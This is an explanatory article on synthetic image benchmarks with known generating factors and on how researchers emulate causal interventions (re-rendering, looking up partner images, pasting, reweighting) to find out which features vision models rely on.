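# Image benchmarks with known generating factors: emulating interventions to test what vision models rely on

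## What it means to know how an image was generated

An image benchmark with known generating factors is a set of synthetic pictures with a record of every choice made in generating each one. The designer decides which properties a picture can have (the shape of an object, its colour, the background, the light) and which tend to occur together, then writes a program that turns a list of values for these properties into pixels. To find out what a vision model depends on, researchers change one property, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the model's output changes.

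Knowing how an image was generated matters because an image classifier can learn to use anything in its labelled training examples that predicts the label. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in pixels and returns a score for each of several labels. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. One of their examples is a network that tells cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the network can do well by relying on the ground, and it then fails on a cow in the desert.

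### Bicycles and cars

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labels bicycles. In its training photographs, the presence of a bicycle and the presence of a car have a correlation of 0.8, which raises the question of whether the network uses cars to decide if a photograph contains a bicycle.

An invented example shows why this is hard to answer from the photographs. Suppose half of them contain a bicycle, half contain a car, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 90% of the photographs with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without a car. One classifier recognises bicycles perfectly and ignores cars. Another ignores bicycles and returns "bicycle" whenever there is a car. On new photographs from the same source, the car detector is still right 90% of the time, so high accuracy does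 little to rule out reliance on cars. Comparing photographs with and without cars does not help either. The bicycle detector returns "bicycle" for 90% of the photographs with a car and 10% of those without, so it appears to depend heavily on cars even though it ignores them.

A more careful tester would compare photographs of a bicycle beside a car with photographs of a bicycle alone. This would expose a network that detects only cars, but most real networks will respond partly to bicycles and partly to cars, and their results are harder to interpret. Bicycles without cars turn up on forest trails and in parks, where the ground, the light and the distance to the camera are also different, so a drop in the bicycle score may come from the missing car or from the change in setting. The tester can also match the photographs on ground and light, but other differences may remain. Goyal and colleagues'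 main objection to the usual statistical corrections is that nobody has a full account of what causes what in natural photographs, so nobody can be confident of having adjusted for everything.

Erasing the car from a photograph is a direct way to test whether the network uses it to score the bicycle. If the bicycle score stays practically the same, the network was not using the car. But something has to fill the erased area. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that such replacements can leave artifacts or produce an image unlike those the network was trained on. The output may then change because of the replacement rather than the car's absence.

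Suppose a program draws a street scene with a car and a bicycle. A tester can run it twice with the same settings, leaving out the car the second time. The two images share the bicycle, the road, the camera position and even the random grain, so any difference in a vision model's output comes from the car. Goyal and colleagues call the average of such differences the causal concept effect, and they can compute it exactly in a controlled process like this one. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, compares an image generator to laboratory apparatus because it has separate, named controls for factors such as lighting and viewpoint. Sarkar concedes that an audit covers only the factors the generator can control. If the program always draws the same kind of shadow under a car, a tester can't use it to learn whether the model relies on the car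 or the shadow.

### Factors, confounders and equations

A generating factor is a property that the designer sets before making an image and records with it. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) call these properties "elementary ingredients" and require that each can change without affecting the others. Shape and colour qualify because, for example, painting a ball red does not change its shape.

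Factors that do not affect each other can still occur together. Suter and colleagues imagine a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are related in its products, although neither causes the other, because the printer determines both. A variable that influences two or more factors, or a factor and the label, and so makes them occur together is called a confounder. In the bicycle example, the kind of place could be a confounder, since city streets tend to have more bicycles and more cars than forest trails.

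The standard way to write this down is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. A homely example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill, where the height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if not. For images, Reddy, Godfrey and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, who built an image set called CANDLE on this pattern, use three kinds of equation, here slightly simplified:

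- C = noise
- Gᵢ = gᵢ(C, noise), for each factor i from 1 to n
- X = f(G₁, …, Gₙ, noise)

C is the confounder. For the bicycle pictures, C is randomly set to "street" or "trail". Each factor Gᵢ depends on C and some randomness of its own. On a street, the program adds a car most of the time, and separately adds a bicycle most of the time. X is the finished image, and f is the drawing program, with noise for things like grain. No factor appears in another factor's equation, so in this model cars do not cause bicycles. C is also absent from the last line because it affects the image only through the factors. Someone who has all the factor values can therefore draw the picture without knowing C.

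The designer of a benchmark with known generating factors wrote the equations that determine its images. Similar equations presumably hold for natural photographs, but no one can write them out.

The benchmark's design must also specify which factor defines the label. This factor is the core feature, here the bicycle. A spurious feature, here the car, predicts the label in the training images but plays no part in defining it. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting spurious correlations, gives an example from a collection of celebrity portraits. When the task is to identify blond people, hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length become spurious features.

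Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), from researchers at TU Darmstadt, gives the example of a model that has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious when the label is the type of bird, but if the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those that come from how people collected the pictures, such as a photographer's signature on every waterbird photograph. Benchmark designers create the second kind on purpose.

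In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness predict each other rather well although neither causes the other. Machine-learning papers rarely keep to this definition. Bell and Wang find papers that call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not what a person would use, or does social harm. A designed benchmark avoids most of this disagreement by stipulating the labelling rule, but that rule doesn't determine which features a model in a hospital should use. According to the TU Darmstadt survey, many papers also use "confounder" for the spurious feature itself, which would make the car the confounder instead of the kind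 of place. The causal meaning is the useful one here because the equations need a name for C.

### Selecting images and setting a factor

There are two ways to collect pictures with cars in them. One is to select the existing pictures that have a car, which statisticians call conditioning on the car. The other is to make the program put a car into every picture, whatever kind of place it shows. This is an intervention, usually written do(car = 1), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

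The results differ because selecting images with cars mostly yields streets, which often have bicycles too, whereas a car that the program is told to insert gives no information about the place. In the equations, intervening means replacing the line that sets the car's value from C with "car = 1" and leaving all other lines unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrow from C to the car, so streets and bicycles stay as common as they were.

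With the numbers from above, the two classifiers return "bicycle" for these shares of the images:

| | Images selected for having a car | Images selected for having no car | All images, car put in | All images, car taken out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle detector | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Car detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Selection makes the bicycle and car detectors look alike, but intervention gives a difference of zero for the bicycle detector and 100 percentage points for the car detector.

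Suter and colleagues prove the general result that, in models of this form, intervening on one factor doesn't change the distribution of any other factor, but conditioning on it can. They also prove that intervening and conditioning give the same images when there is no confounding. So a designer who flips a coin to decide whether each picture gets a car can later sort the pictures by whether they have one, instead of intervening, for the same reason that medical trials assign drugs at random.

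Goyal and colleagues note that all this assumes one factor can be changed while the others stay the same, which may fail when two properties exclude each other. For example, a program cannot set "night" to true and keep "bright noon sun".

### Two kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the known right answer against which researchers check a method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two things that could serve as ground truth for designed images. The first is which features are responsible for the label in the process that produced the data. The second is which features influence the trained model's output, whether or not the model has learned the intended relationship.

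The car alone determines the car detector's output, even though the bicycle alone determines the label. An explanation that highlights the car is therefore wrong about the labels but right about the model, and a developer looking for faults needs that explanation. Lowering the explanation method's score for missing the bicycle would penalize it for an error the model made.

A high score doesn't show which features a model uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) includes a network that classified every image in a synthetic set correctly while ignoring some of the features its designers had meant it to use. The design of a synthetic set tells us how the images were generated, but to know what the model relies on, researchers have to intervene on the images and record what the model does, or build the network by hand.

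Researchers disagree about whether it matters more for an explanation to be true to the model or true to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this depends on the use, and they discuss credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. Someone whom a bank has turned down wants to know what the bank's model did, whereas a biologist uses a model only to learn about the genes.

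Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, arguing that an account of the model alone is not enough for the purposes people have in mind. In their simplest example, a model receives two numbers, a and b, where b is unrelated to the label y, and a = y − b. The best model adds them, since a + b = y. It gives b as much weight as a, although b alone does not predict y, because adding b cancels the disturbance in a. Age can play this role in a medical model that uses blood pressure, and lighting can play it in an image. If a report correctly marks age as important to such a model, a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that age predicts the disease.

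The example also shows that the result of an intervention depends on what is held fixed. Changing b while holding a fixed changes the output, but if a is allowed to change with b, as its equation requires, the output stays the same. Re-rendering a scene under a different lamp is the second kind of intervention, because the light alters every surface it falls on. A network that uses information about the light only to correct for it will show no reliance on lighting in such a test, even if a map of important pixels highlights the whole image. Haufe and colleagues are therefore right that interpreting what a model does with an input requires the equations behind the data, which is a reason to use benchmarks where those equations are available.

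### What researchers test with them

The most direct use is in testing classifiers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, stress that a model can score well on test images that resemble the training images while relying on evidence, such as surface texture, that is not part of the task's causal structure. Changing the texture while keeping the object the same reveals this reliance.

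Benchmarks with known generating factors can also test explanation methods, many of which score each pixel or region for its importance to the output. Ordinary photographs provide nothing to check these scores against, but when testers can remove part of an object, they can compare its score with the measured effect on the output. Haufe and colleagues add that failing such a test can be enough to reject a method, while passing provides only partial support, because no synthetic dataset covers everything that real data contain.

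Other models are meant to encode an image as a short list of numbers that can be used for many tasks. Suter and colleagues give the example of a robot that must grasp objects and therefore needs their shape and position but not their colour. Ideally, the numbers that encode shape don't change when only the colour changes. Reddy and colleagues also ask whether a model encodes separate factors in separate numbers when a confounder has made those factors correlated in the training images.

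The newest use is testing features inside large vision models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity using many units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person would recognise. But a unit may be active for most birds with striped bellies and actually be responding to a background those birds share. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of images designed to differ in only one attribute, such as whether the belly is solid or striped, and checks whether the unit responds to the change.

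## Designing the factors, the confounders and the labels

The designer of an image benchmark first chooses which properties the program will control and which values each can take. These choices limit what the benchmark can test. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists six factors for a set of small black-and-white pictures of flat shapes: colour, shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. But colour has only one value, white, so researchers cannot use dSprites to test whether a model relies on colour.

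### Full grids

The other five factors in dSprites have 3, 6, 40, 32 and 32 values. The set contains every combination exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) uses the same design for a coloured object in a simple room. It combines ten hues each for the floor, wall and object with eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations, which makes 480,000 images.

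In a full grid the factors are independent. Hearts are as common on the left of the picture as on the right, so knowing the shape does not help predict the position. Selecting images by one factor therefore gives the same result as intervening on it, as Suter and colleagues proved for sets without confounding. Each image also has partners that differ from it in only one factor. Matthey and colleagues stored their images in a fixed order, so a tester can find these partners by counting. Vertical position changes fastest, so the image 32 places later usually shows the same shape one step to the side. They added no noise, so nothing else changes.

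The main drawback of a full grid is its size. A seventh factor with ten values would turn the 480,000 images of 3D Shapes into 4.8 million. A full grid also has no correlations between factors, so a classifier trained on all of it has no spurious feature to learn. A designer can create one by leaving images out. Reddy and colleagues did this with dSprites, keeping small squares at the top left, medium ellipses in the middle and large hearts at the bottom right, each with its own range of orientations. The images they left out are still in the full grid, so a tester can use some of them, such as large squares at the bottom right, as conflict images.

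### Factors that a confounder links

Reddy and colleagues built CANDLE because they wanted more realistic pictures, with correlations that have a reason in the scene. They placed a simple object in a panoramic photograph of a real place, using the free 3D program Blender. The photographs record how bright the surroundings are in each direction, so the object takes on the light of the place and casts a shadow in it. There are six factors:

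| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Scene | 16 places, such as a bridge, a beach and a tunnel |
| Object | cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) |
| Size | small, medium, large |
| Colour | red, blue, yellow, purple, orange |
| Rotation | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90° |
| Added lamp | left, overhead, right |

These values allow 21,600 combinations, but CANDLE has only 12,546 images, each 320 pixels wide and 240 high. Reddy and colleagues list combinations they excluded, with reasons. Some exclusions keep the scene plausible. For example, a large cube would take up too much of the indoor scene. Others keep the object visible, since yellow blends into the warm colours of the bridge and small objects almost vanish in the grassland. A few avoid rendering flaws, such as cones that look too shiny in the tunnel.

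The exclusions work like a confounder. Large objects never appear in the hall, so size helps to predict the scene. *Causality in Neural Networks* (Reddy, 2021) describes it as very natural in the real world for certain objects to appear in certain colours against certain backgrounds. Reddy and colleagues call this kind of pattern observed confounding.

However, the published list of exclusions does not account for all the missing combinations. It removes 5,454 of the 21,600 combinations and leaves 16,146, but CANDLE has only 12,546 images. At least 3,600 permitted combinations are therefore missing too, so counting the combinations in the image records is safer than relying on the list.

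Reddy and colleagues also describe the mismatch between the added lamp and the scene's own light as an unobserved confounder. With the lamp on the left, an object may still get much of its light from the sun on the right of the photograph. This is not strictly a confounder, because the sun doesn't influence where the program puts the lamp. But changing the scene changes both the background and the shading on the object, so a tester who swaps scenes can't tell which of the two the model responded to.

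A third problem is that an object's apparent size also depends on its distance, which is not among the six factors. The program's scale values for medium and large are 2 and 2.5, so a large object looks the same size as a medium one when it is 1.25 times as far away. A model that seems to recognise size may only be measuring how many pixels the object covers. CANDLE includes a bounding box for each object, the smallest rectangle around it in the image, so testers can check for this.

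Rotation is a weaker factor than it appears in the table. The program turns objects around the vertical axis, so a sphere looks the same at every angle and a cube looks the same at 0° and 90°. When rotation leaves the pixels unchanged, no test can show that a model relies on it.

The camera and the object in CANDLE also shift slightly at random from image to image. Two images whose records differ only in colour are therefore not an exact counterfactual pair, although they would be in dSprites. To get an exact pair, a tester has to rerun the published rendering program with the same random settings.

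### Factors that cause one another

In both designs so far, no factor influences another. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses images in which some do, because its model was meant to learn causal links. Its Pendulum set shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The program picks the angles of the pendulum and the light independently, each within about 45° of the middle, and then calculates the shadow's position and length by trigonometry. The set has about 7,000 images and four recorded factors, and the two shadow factors are effects of the two angles.

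A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the light comes from far away, so that its rays are parallel. They fall on level ground at an angle λ from the vertical, and a rod of length r hangs at an angle θ, measured in the same direction. Then:

shadow length = r × |sin(θ − λ)| / cos λ

If a 10-centimetre rod hangs straight down and the light falls at 45°, its shadow is 10 centimetres long. If the rod swings to 45°, parallel to the rays, the shadow shrinks to almost nothing.

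Intervening on the rod therefore changes the shadow too. Intervening on the shadow leaves the rod and the light unchanged, so it can produce physically impossible pictures, such as a long shadow behind a rod that points straight at the light. A counterfactual pair for the rod's angle includes the change in the shadow, so a tester who wants to know whether a model relies on the rod itself must hold the shadow fixed and accept impossible pictures.

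In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) conclude that scoring on CANDLE can reasonably require a model's encoding of one factor to stay the same when another changes. The same rule would penalise a model on Pendulum for correctly changing its encoding of the shadow when the light moves.

Pendulum's shadow has no randomness of its own. *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods* (2022) points out that such deterministic relationships can often be inverted, so someone who knows the shadow can work out where the sun was. Correlations in the images then don't show which factor causes which, and a model may learn to move the sun when someone moves the shadow. Ong and colleagues added noise to the shadow's values, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the values, to match their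 method's assumption that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Under that assumption, it can be possible to infer the causal direction from the data if the relationships are nonlinear and the factors are observed directly. Ong and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not hold in general for factors that a model has to extract from images.

Later datasets have more factors. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*, considered Pendulum's four factors too few for a serious test. They used every combination of seven object shapes, seven object colours, seven sizes, twenty light directions and six light colours, which gives 41,160 images, and calculated the effects, the shadow and the floor colour, in Blender. Object colour is a distraction with no causal link to any other factor. They made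 one version with parallel sunlight and another with a nearby lamp, because the two kinds of light cast shadows differently.

*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) changed how the values are distributed. Its dataset, Filter, has 12,000 Blender images of a translucent coloured triangle between a lamp and a coloured surface. The triangle's size and height determine the shadow's shape, and the colours of the triangle and the surface determine the shadow's colour. Many models assume that factors follow a single bell curve, but in Filter the height clusters around two values, 1.1 and 1.8, and the triangle's colour clusters around red, blue and yellow. This makes Filter a harder test for such models, but it also leaves fewer images with values in between. If a tester sets the height to 1.45, the training set may contain few similar images, so a change in the model's output could come from the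 value being unfamiliar.

### Setting the strength of a correlation

The correlations between CANDLE's factors follow from a list of excluded combinations, so its designers did not choose their strength. Using a hidden variable gives finer control over how strongly factors correlate.

Suppose a program draws circles and squares in red or blue. For each image it first flips a fair coin, U, which does not appear in the picture. On heads, it makes the shape a circle with probability 0.9 and, independently, makes the colour red with probability 0.9. On tails, it does the same with square and blue.

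An image matches if it shows a red circle or a blue square. This happens when shape and colour both follow the coin (probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or when neither does (probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So 82% of the images match, and the correlation between shape and colour is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Out of 10,000 images, about 4,100 are red circles, 4,100 blue squares, 900 blue circles and 900 red squares.

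If each factor follows the coin with probability q, the share of matching images is q² + (1 − q)² and the correlation is (2q − 1)²:

| q | Matching images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The correlation is lower than q because both factors have to follow the coin. A correlation of 0.8, as in the bicycle example, requires q ≈ 0.95.

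A simpler program without the hidden coin picks a shape at random, uses it as the label, and gives the image the matching colour 82% of the time. This produces the same mix of red circles, blue squares and other combinations, so a classifier can't distinguish the two programs from the training images.

When a tester intervenes on the shape to turn a red circle into a square, the first program leaves it red. In the second program, the colour depends on the label, so rerunning it with the same random numbers produces a blue square. Because both factors have changed, the tester can't attribute a difference in the model's output to either one alone. Fixing the colour separately avoids this problem. Intervening on the colour doesn't cause it, because neither program uses the colour to choose the shape.

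The coin has another advantage if the designer saves its result with each image. Among the images where it came up heads, 90% of the circles are red and so are 90% of the squares. Shape and color are uncorrelated within the heads group and within the tails group, so a tester can compare images within each group and get the same result as an intervention. The second program has no saved variable that allows this comparison.

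### Defining the label

In a full grid, any factor with more than one value can be the label. A designer can make shape the label and colour the spurious feature, then swap them. If a model relies on colour in both versions, it may do so because colour is easier to learn than shape.

The label should depend on a factor in the image, not on the hidden coin. If shape is the label, a classifier that uses shape is always right, while one that uses colour is right 82% of the time. If the designer uses the coin as the label, shape and colour each predict it correctly 90% of the time. Using both does not help, because the classifier can only guess in the 18% of images where they disagree. Neither is then the core feature, so the designer has no basis for calling reliance on colour a mistake.

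If the labels contain random errors, the choice between the two programs also matters during training. Suppose the designer flips 25% of the labels, so that shape predicts the resulting label only 75% of the time. If the colour matches that label in 82% of images, it is a better predictor than shape. If the coin instead links the colour to the shape in 82% of images, the colour matches the label in only 0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 66% of them. A reported "82% correlation with the label" is therefore hard to interpret without the equations.

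### Missing combinations

With q = 1, there are no red squares or blue circles. Reddy and colleagues built a similar set of 432 images in which every cylinder is red, every cone green and every cube blue, so six of the nine possible combinations of shape and colour never appear.

In such a training set, the label "cylinder" could refer to either the shape or the colour. This ambiguity can be deliberate, because it lets testers see which feature a model relies on when both work equally well. The test images must then include the combinations of shape and colour missing from training, so that testers can tell which feature the model is using.

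Gaps also arise by chance. With q = 0.99, red squares make up about 1% of the images, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Adding factors increases the number of possible combinations, so a table for each pair of factors can have no gaps even when many combinations of three or four are missing.

Rendering the missing images does not always help. A tester could use CANDLE's public program to put a yellow sphere on the bridge, but Reddy and colleagues left such images out because the object is hard to see there. A wrong answer might therefore only show that the model could not see the sphere.

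### Accidental confounding

Factors that are generated independently can become correlated if someone later filters the images by an effect the factors share. In Pendulum, the program picks the angles of the rod and the light separately. Suppose a designer then keeps only the pictures with short shadows, perhaps because long ones run off the edge. A short shadow requires the rod to be nearly parallel to the light's rays, so the two angles are positively correlated in the remaining pictures, even though the designer filtered only by shadow length.

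*Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) describes a filter that should be checked in this way. The researchers filtered Causal Circuit, a set of images of a robot arm above buttons that light up, where the arm's position affects the lights. They kept only images that fit the causal graph, the diagram of which factor influences which. This removes contradictions, but it can also change how often the remaining factor values occur together.

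A designer can find accidental confounding among the recorded factors by computing their correlations after the last filtering step. These correlations would not reveal a link to an unrecorded factor, such as the distance to the object in CANDLE.

### A graph that the data contradict

Yang and colleagues also tested their model on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labeled with attributes such as age and gender. No program generated these faces, so the researchers had to propose the causal graphs themselves, and the graphs may not be true of the images. In one graph, age and gender each influence baldness and beards. In the other, gender and smiling influence whether the eyes are open, and smiling also influences whether the mouth is open.

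The first graph has no arrow between age and gender and no common cause of the two, so they should be independent. Zhu and colleagues checked this with a chi-squared test, which compares the number of images in each combination of age and gender with the number expected under independence. The p-value was about 0.00001, meaning that a mismatch at least this large would be very unlikely if age and gender were independent. The second graph also failed, because it implies that gender is unrelated to smiling and to open mouths, but gender was related to both.

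These tests show that the graphs are wrong for this collection, but a p-value does not measure how wrong. With 200,000 images, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce a p-value of 0.00001.

Zhu and colleagues corrected the first set by resampling. For each photograph they picked at random, they added another with the same age label and the opposite gender, which made age and gender independent. They recommended dropping the second set because they found it ethically troubling to assume that gender causes people's eyes to be open or closed.

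The repair makes the images match one prediction of the graph, but it does not show that the graph's arrows are right. Different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence, and nobody can change a person's age and rerun the process that produced their photograph to see whether the beard changes.

This fix has not become standard. Jin and colleagues again used a graph in which age and gender influence baldness and beards, and assumed that causes with no arrows leading into them are independent. But they picked 30,000 CelebA images at random, which preserves any correlation between those causes in the collection. Their own Filter images are a safer test of the same model because the program that generated them follows the graph.

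## Carrying out an intervention on an image feature

The most direct way to intervene on an image feature is to change one value in the program that drew the image and run it again. Testers who can't do that have other ways to emulate the intervention:

| Route | What the tester needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering | The program and the noise behind each image | An exact counterfactual pair |
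| Looking up a partner | Every combination of factor values, already drawn | An exact pair, for the stored values only |
| Cutting and pasting | An outline of the object | A pair, often with flaws in edges and lighting |
| Reweighting | A record of the confounder for every image | Weighted groups of images, but no pairs |
| Editing with a learned generator | Labelled images to train it on | An approximate pair |

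### Rendering the image again

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes Judea Pearl's three steps for working out what would have happened in a particular case if a chosen variable had been different. The first step, abduction, is to infer the noise values for that case. The second, action, is to replace the chosen variable's equation with its new value. The third, prediction, is to recompute the other variables using the inferred noise.

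Abduction is the hard step for a photograph because its noise is unknown. For a designed image, it may only require opening a saved file. To remove the car from a street scene, the tester loads the saved values and noise, sets the car factor to 0 and renders the image again. This mainly requires computing time, since testing five factors on 10,000 images takes at least 50,000 new renders.

Reusing the random seed does not always keep the rest of the image the same. Many programs take all their random numbers from one sequence. If the program picks a random paint colour only when there is a car, removing the car shifts every later random number, so the trees and the grain change as well. Saving each noise value under its own name prevents this.

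### Effects that have to change too

As with the rod and its shadow in Pendulum, a counterfactual pair has to include the effects of the factor that changes. CausalCircuit, the set of robot-arm images mentioned earlier, shows how this works when the effects are partly random. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, built it in a simulator. The arm hovers over a red, a green and a blue button, each with its own light. The arm's position determines how far it presses each button, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in the centre). The program then calculates an average brightness v for each light:

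- v(green) = 0.2 + 0.6 × press(green)
- v(blue) = 0.2 + 0.6 × press(blue)
- v(red) = 0.2 + 0.6 × [press(red) + brightness(green) + brightness(blue)], with the sum in brackets capped at 1

The actual brightness is a random number between 0 and 1 whose average is v. Pressing the green button therefore tends to turn on the green light, which tends to turn on the red one.

Qualcomm's *Causal Circuit Dataset* page describes how the program intervenes on a target, which is the arm position or one of the lights. The program draws new noise for the target, keeps the noise of the other three variables, and recomputes their values from the equations. The target no longer depends on its usual causes, so a green light can come on when its button isn't pressed.

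Suppose the arm moves from a gap between the buttons to the centre of the green one, and every light has middling noise. The brightnesses, rounded to one decimal, are then:

| Light | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Red | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The red light doubles in brightness although the arm never touches its button. Intervening on the red light would change nothing else, because no other factor depends on it.

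A tester could also move the arm and leave all the lights as they were. Brehmer and colleagues made both kinds of edit with a model trained on these images. Changing only the number that encodes the arm moved the arm, while intervening on the arm also turned on lights. A classifier that uses only the red light would respond to the full intervention on the arm, but not to the arm moving by itself. A report that a model "relies on the arm" should therefore state what happened to the lights.

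Qualcomm provides 120,000 before-and-after pairs, with the values, the noise and the target of each intervention. Some pairs have no target, which makes them useful controls. The new values are random, so a tester who wants the arm in a particular place has to search for a suitable pair. *CausalVLBench* (2025), a test for models that take both images and text, shows a model two pictures and asks which variable changed first.

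### Pairs and fresh samples

A tester could instead generate one batch of images with the green button pressed and another without, using new noise for every image. Both batches would be correct samples from an intervention, but an image from one batch would not form a counterfactual pair with an image from the other.

The noise in CausalCircuit is large enough to distort the measured effect of pressing a button if it differs between the images being compared. If a higher noise value means a brighter light, a green light with noise 0.9 has brightness 0.44 when the arm is away and 0.97 when it presses the button. With noise 0.1, the brightness values are 0.03 and 0.56. Pressing the button adds about 0.54 in both cases. But a tester who compares an unpressed image with noise 0.9 and a pressed image with noise 0.1 finds a difference of only 0.12.

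Over many images the noise averages out, so comparing pairs of images and comparing separate batches give the same average effect. Only pairs show the effect on individual images. If removing a car raises a classifier's score by 10 points on half the images and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, the batches with and without the car have the same average score, and the tester may conclude that the car has no influence.

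### Looking up the partner image

A full grid has an image for every combination of factor values, so it already contains the result of every intervention on those factors, and the tester doesn't need to render anything. In dSprites, the images are stored in a fixed order, so the tester can find the image that differs only in the changed factor by calculating its position in the list.

If the factors in an image set affect one another, the tester would first have to calculate how the intervention changes the other factors, then find an image with all the resulting values. When the values are continuous and include noise, the set almost never contains an exact match.

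CANDLE lacks some combinations of factors, so many of its images have no partner for some changes. Testing only the images that have partners skews the sample towards certain scenes and sizes.

### Cutting, pasting and overlaying

An outline of the object is enough to move it to a new background. The outline takes the form of a mask, which gives each pixel a number m, 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. For every pixel:

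new value = m × object + (1 − m) × background

At the boundary, m can lie between 0 and 1, which blends the two. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, Counterfactual Generative Networks, that uses this formula with separately learned generators for shape, texture and background. The system can give one object the texture of another. The paper criticizes it for being limited to those three factors and because training a generator for each one takes a lot of computation.

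Pasting is easy, but it doesn't recompute the effects of the change on the rest of the image. A cow cut from a meadow and pasted onto sand casts no shadow there and may still have a greenish tint from the grass. If the mask is slightly too large, a rim of grass is pasted along with the cow. A classifier that responds to any of these flaws will seem to rely on the background.

The tester can estimate the size of this error by also pasting the cow onto a different meadow. That image has the same kinds of flaws but the usual type of background, so it is a fairer comparison for the cow on sand than the original photograph is.

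Removing something also brings back the problem of what to put in the gap. FunnyBirds, a dataset of rendered birds, includes birds with missing parts in its training set so that pictures with parts removed differ less from what a classifier was trained on.

### Reweighting recorded images

Sometimes the tester can't change any image but knows the confounder's value for each one. In the set of 10,000 images of red or blue circles and squares, shape and colour each follow a coin flip 90% of the time. Of the 5,000 red images, 4,500 come from heads and 500 from tails. If the program had made every image red, half would have come from tails, since the coin is fair.

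The tester can correct for this by counting each red image from heads 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times and each red image from tails 1/0.1 = 10 times. Each group then counts as 5,000 images. The share of circles among the red images falls from 82% to 50%, as it would if the program had set the colour to red regardless of the coin.

The general rule is the adjustment formula:

p(x | do(g)) = Σ_c p(x | g, c) p(c)

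Here x is the image, g the value of the factor and c the value of the confounder. The formula groups the images that have g by their value of c, then mixes the groups in the proportions p(c) found in the whole collection. Just selecting the images with g would mix the groups in the proportions p(c | g), which gives too much weight to heads. Since p(x | g, c) p(c) equals p(x, g, c) / p(g | c), the tester can apply the formula by weighting each image that has g by 1/p(g | c).

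Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, used such weights to draw new training sets from old ones. In one experiment, a classifier had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images where brightness was a strong clue to the digit. When trained on the original images, it was right 96% of the time on similar images, but 58% of the time on images where brightness and digit were unrelated. Training on the reweighted images raised accuracy on the unrelated set to 93%.

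The formula is valid under three conditions:

- The recorded variables account for everything that links the factor to the image, apart from the factor's own influence.
- None of the recorded variables is an effect of the factor.
- Every value of the confounder that occurs in the collection also occurs together with the factor value of interest.

The digit experiment is a borderline case for the second condition. Little and Badawy's diagram shows brightness influencing the digit label, but they describe the digit as determining the brightness. If their description is right, an intervention on the digit would also change the brightness. Reweighting instead gives the result of changing the digit while drawing the brightness independently. This is a different intervention, but it is still what training the classifier required.

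An unrecorded confounder breaks the first condition. If nobody saved the coin tosses, the tester can't calculate p(g | c) or work it out from the images, because the program without a coin, which gives each shape its matching colour 82% of the time, produces the same mix of images. But after an intervention that makes every shape a square, 50% of the squares are blue in the program with the coin and 82% in the program without it.

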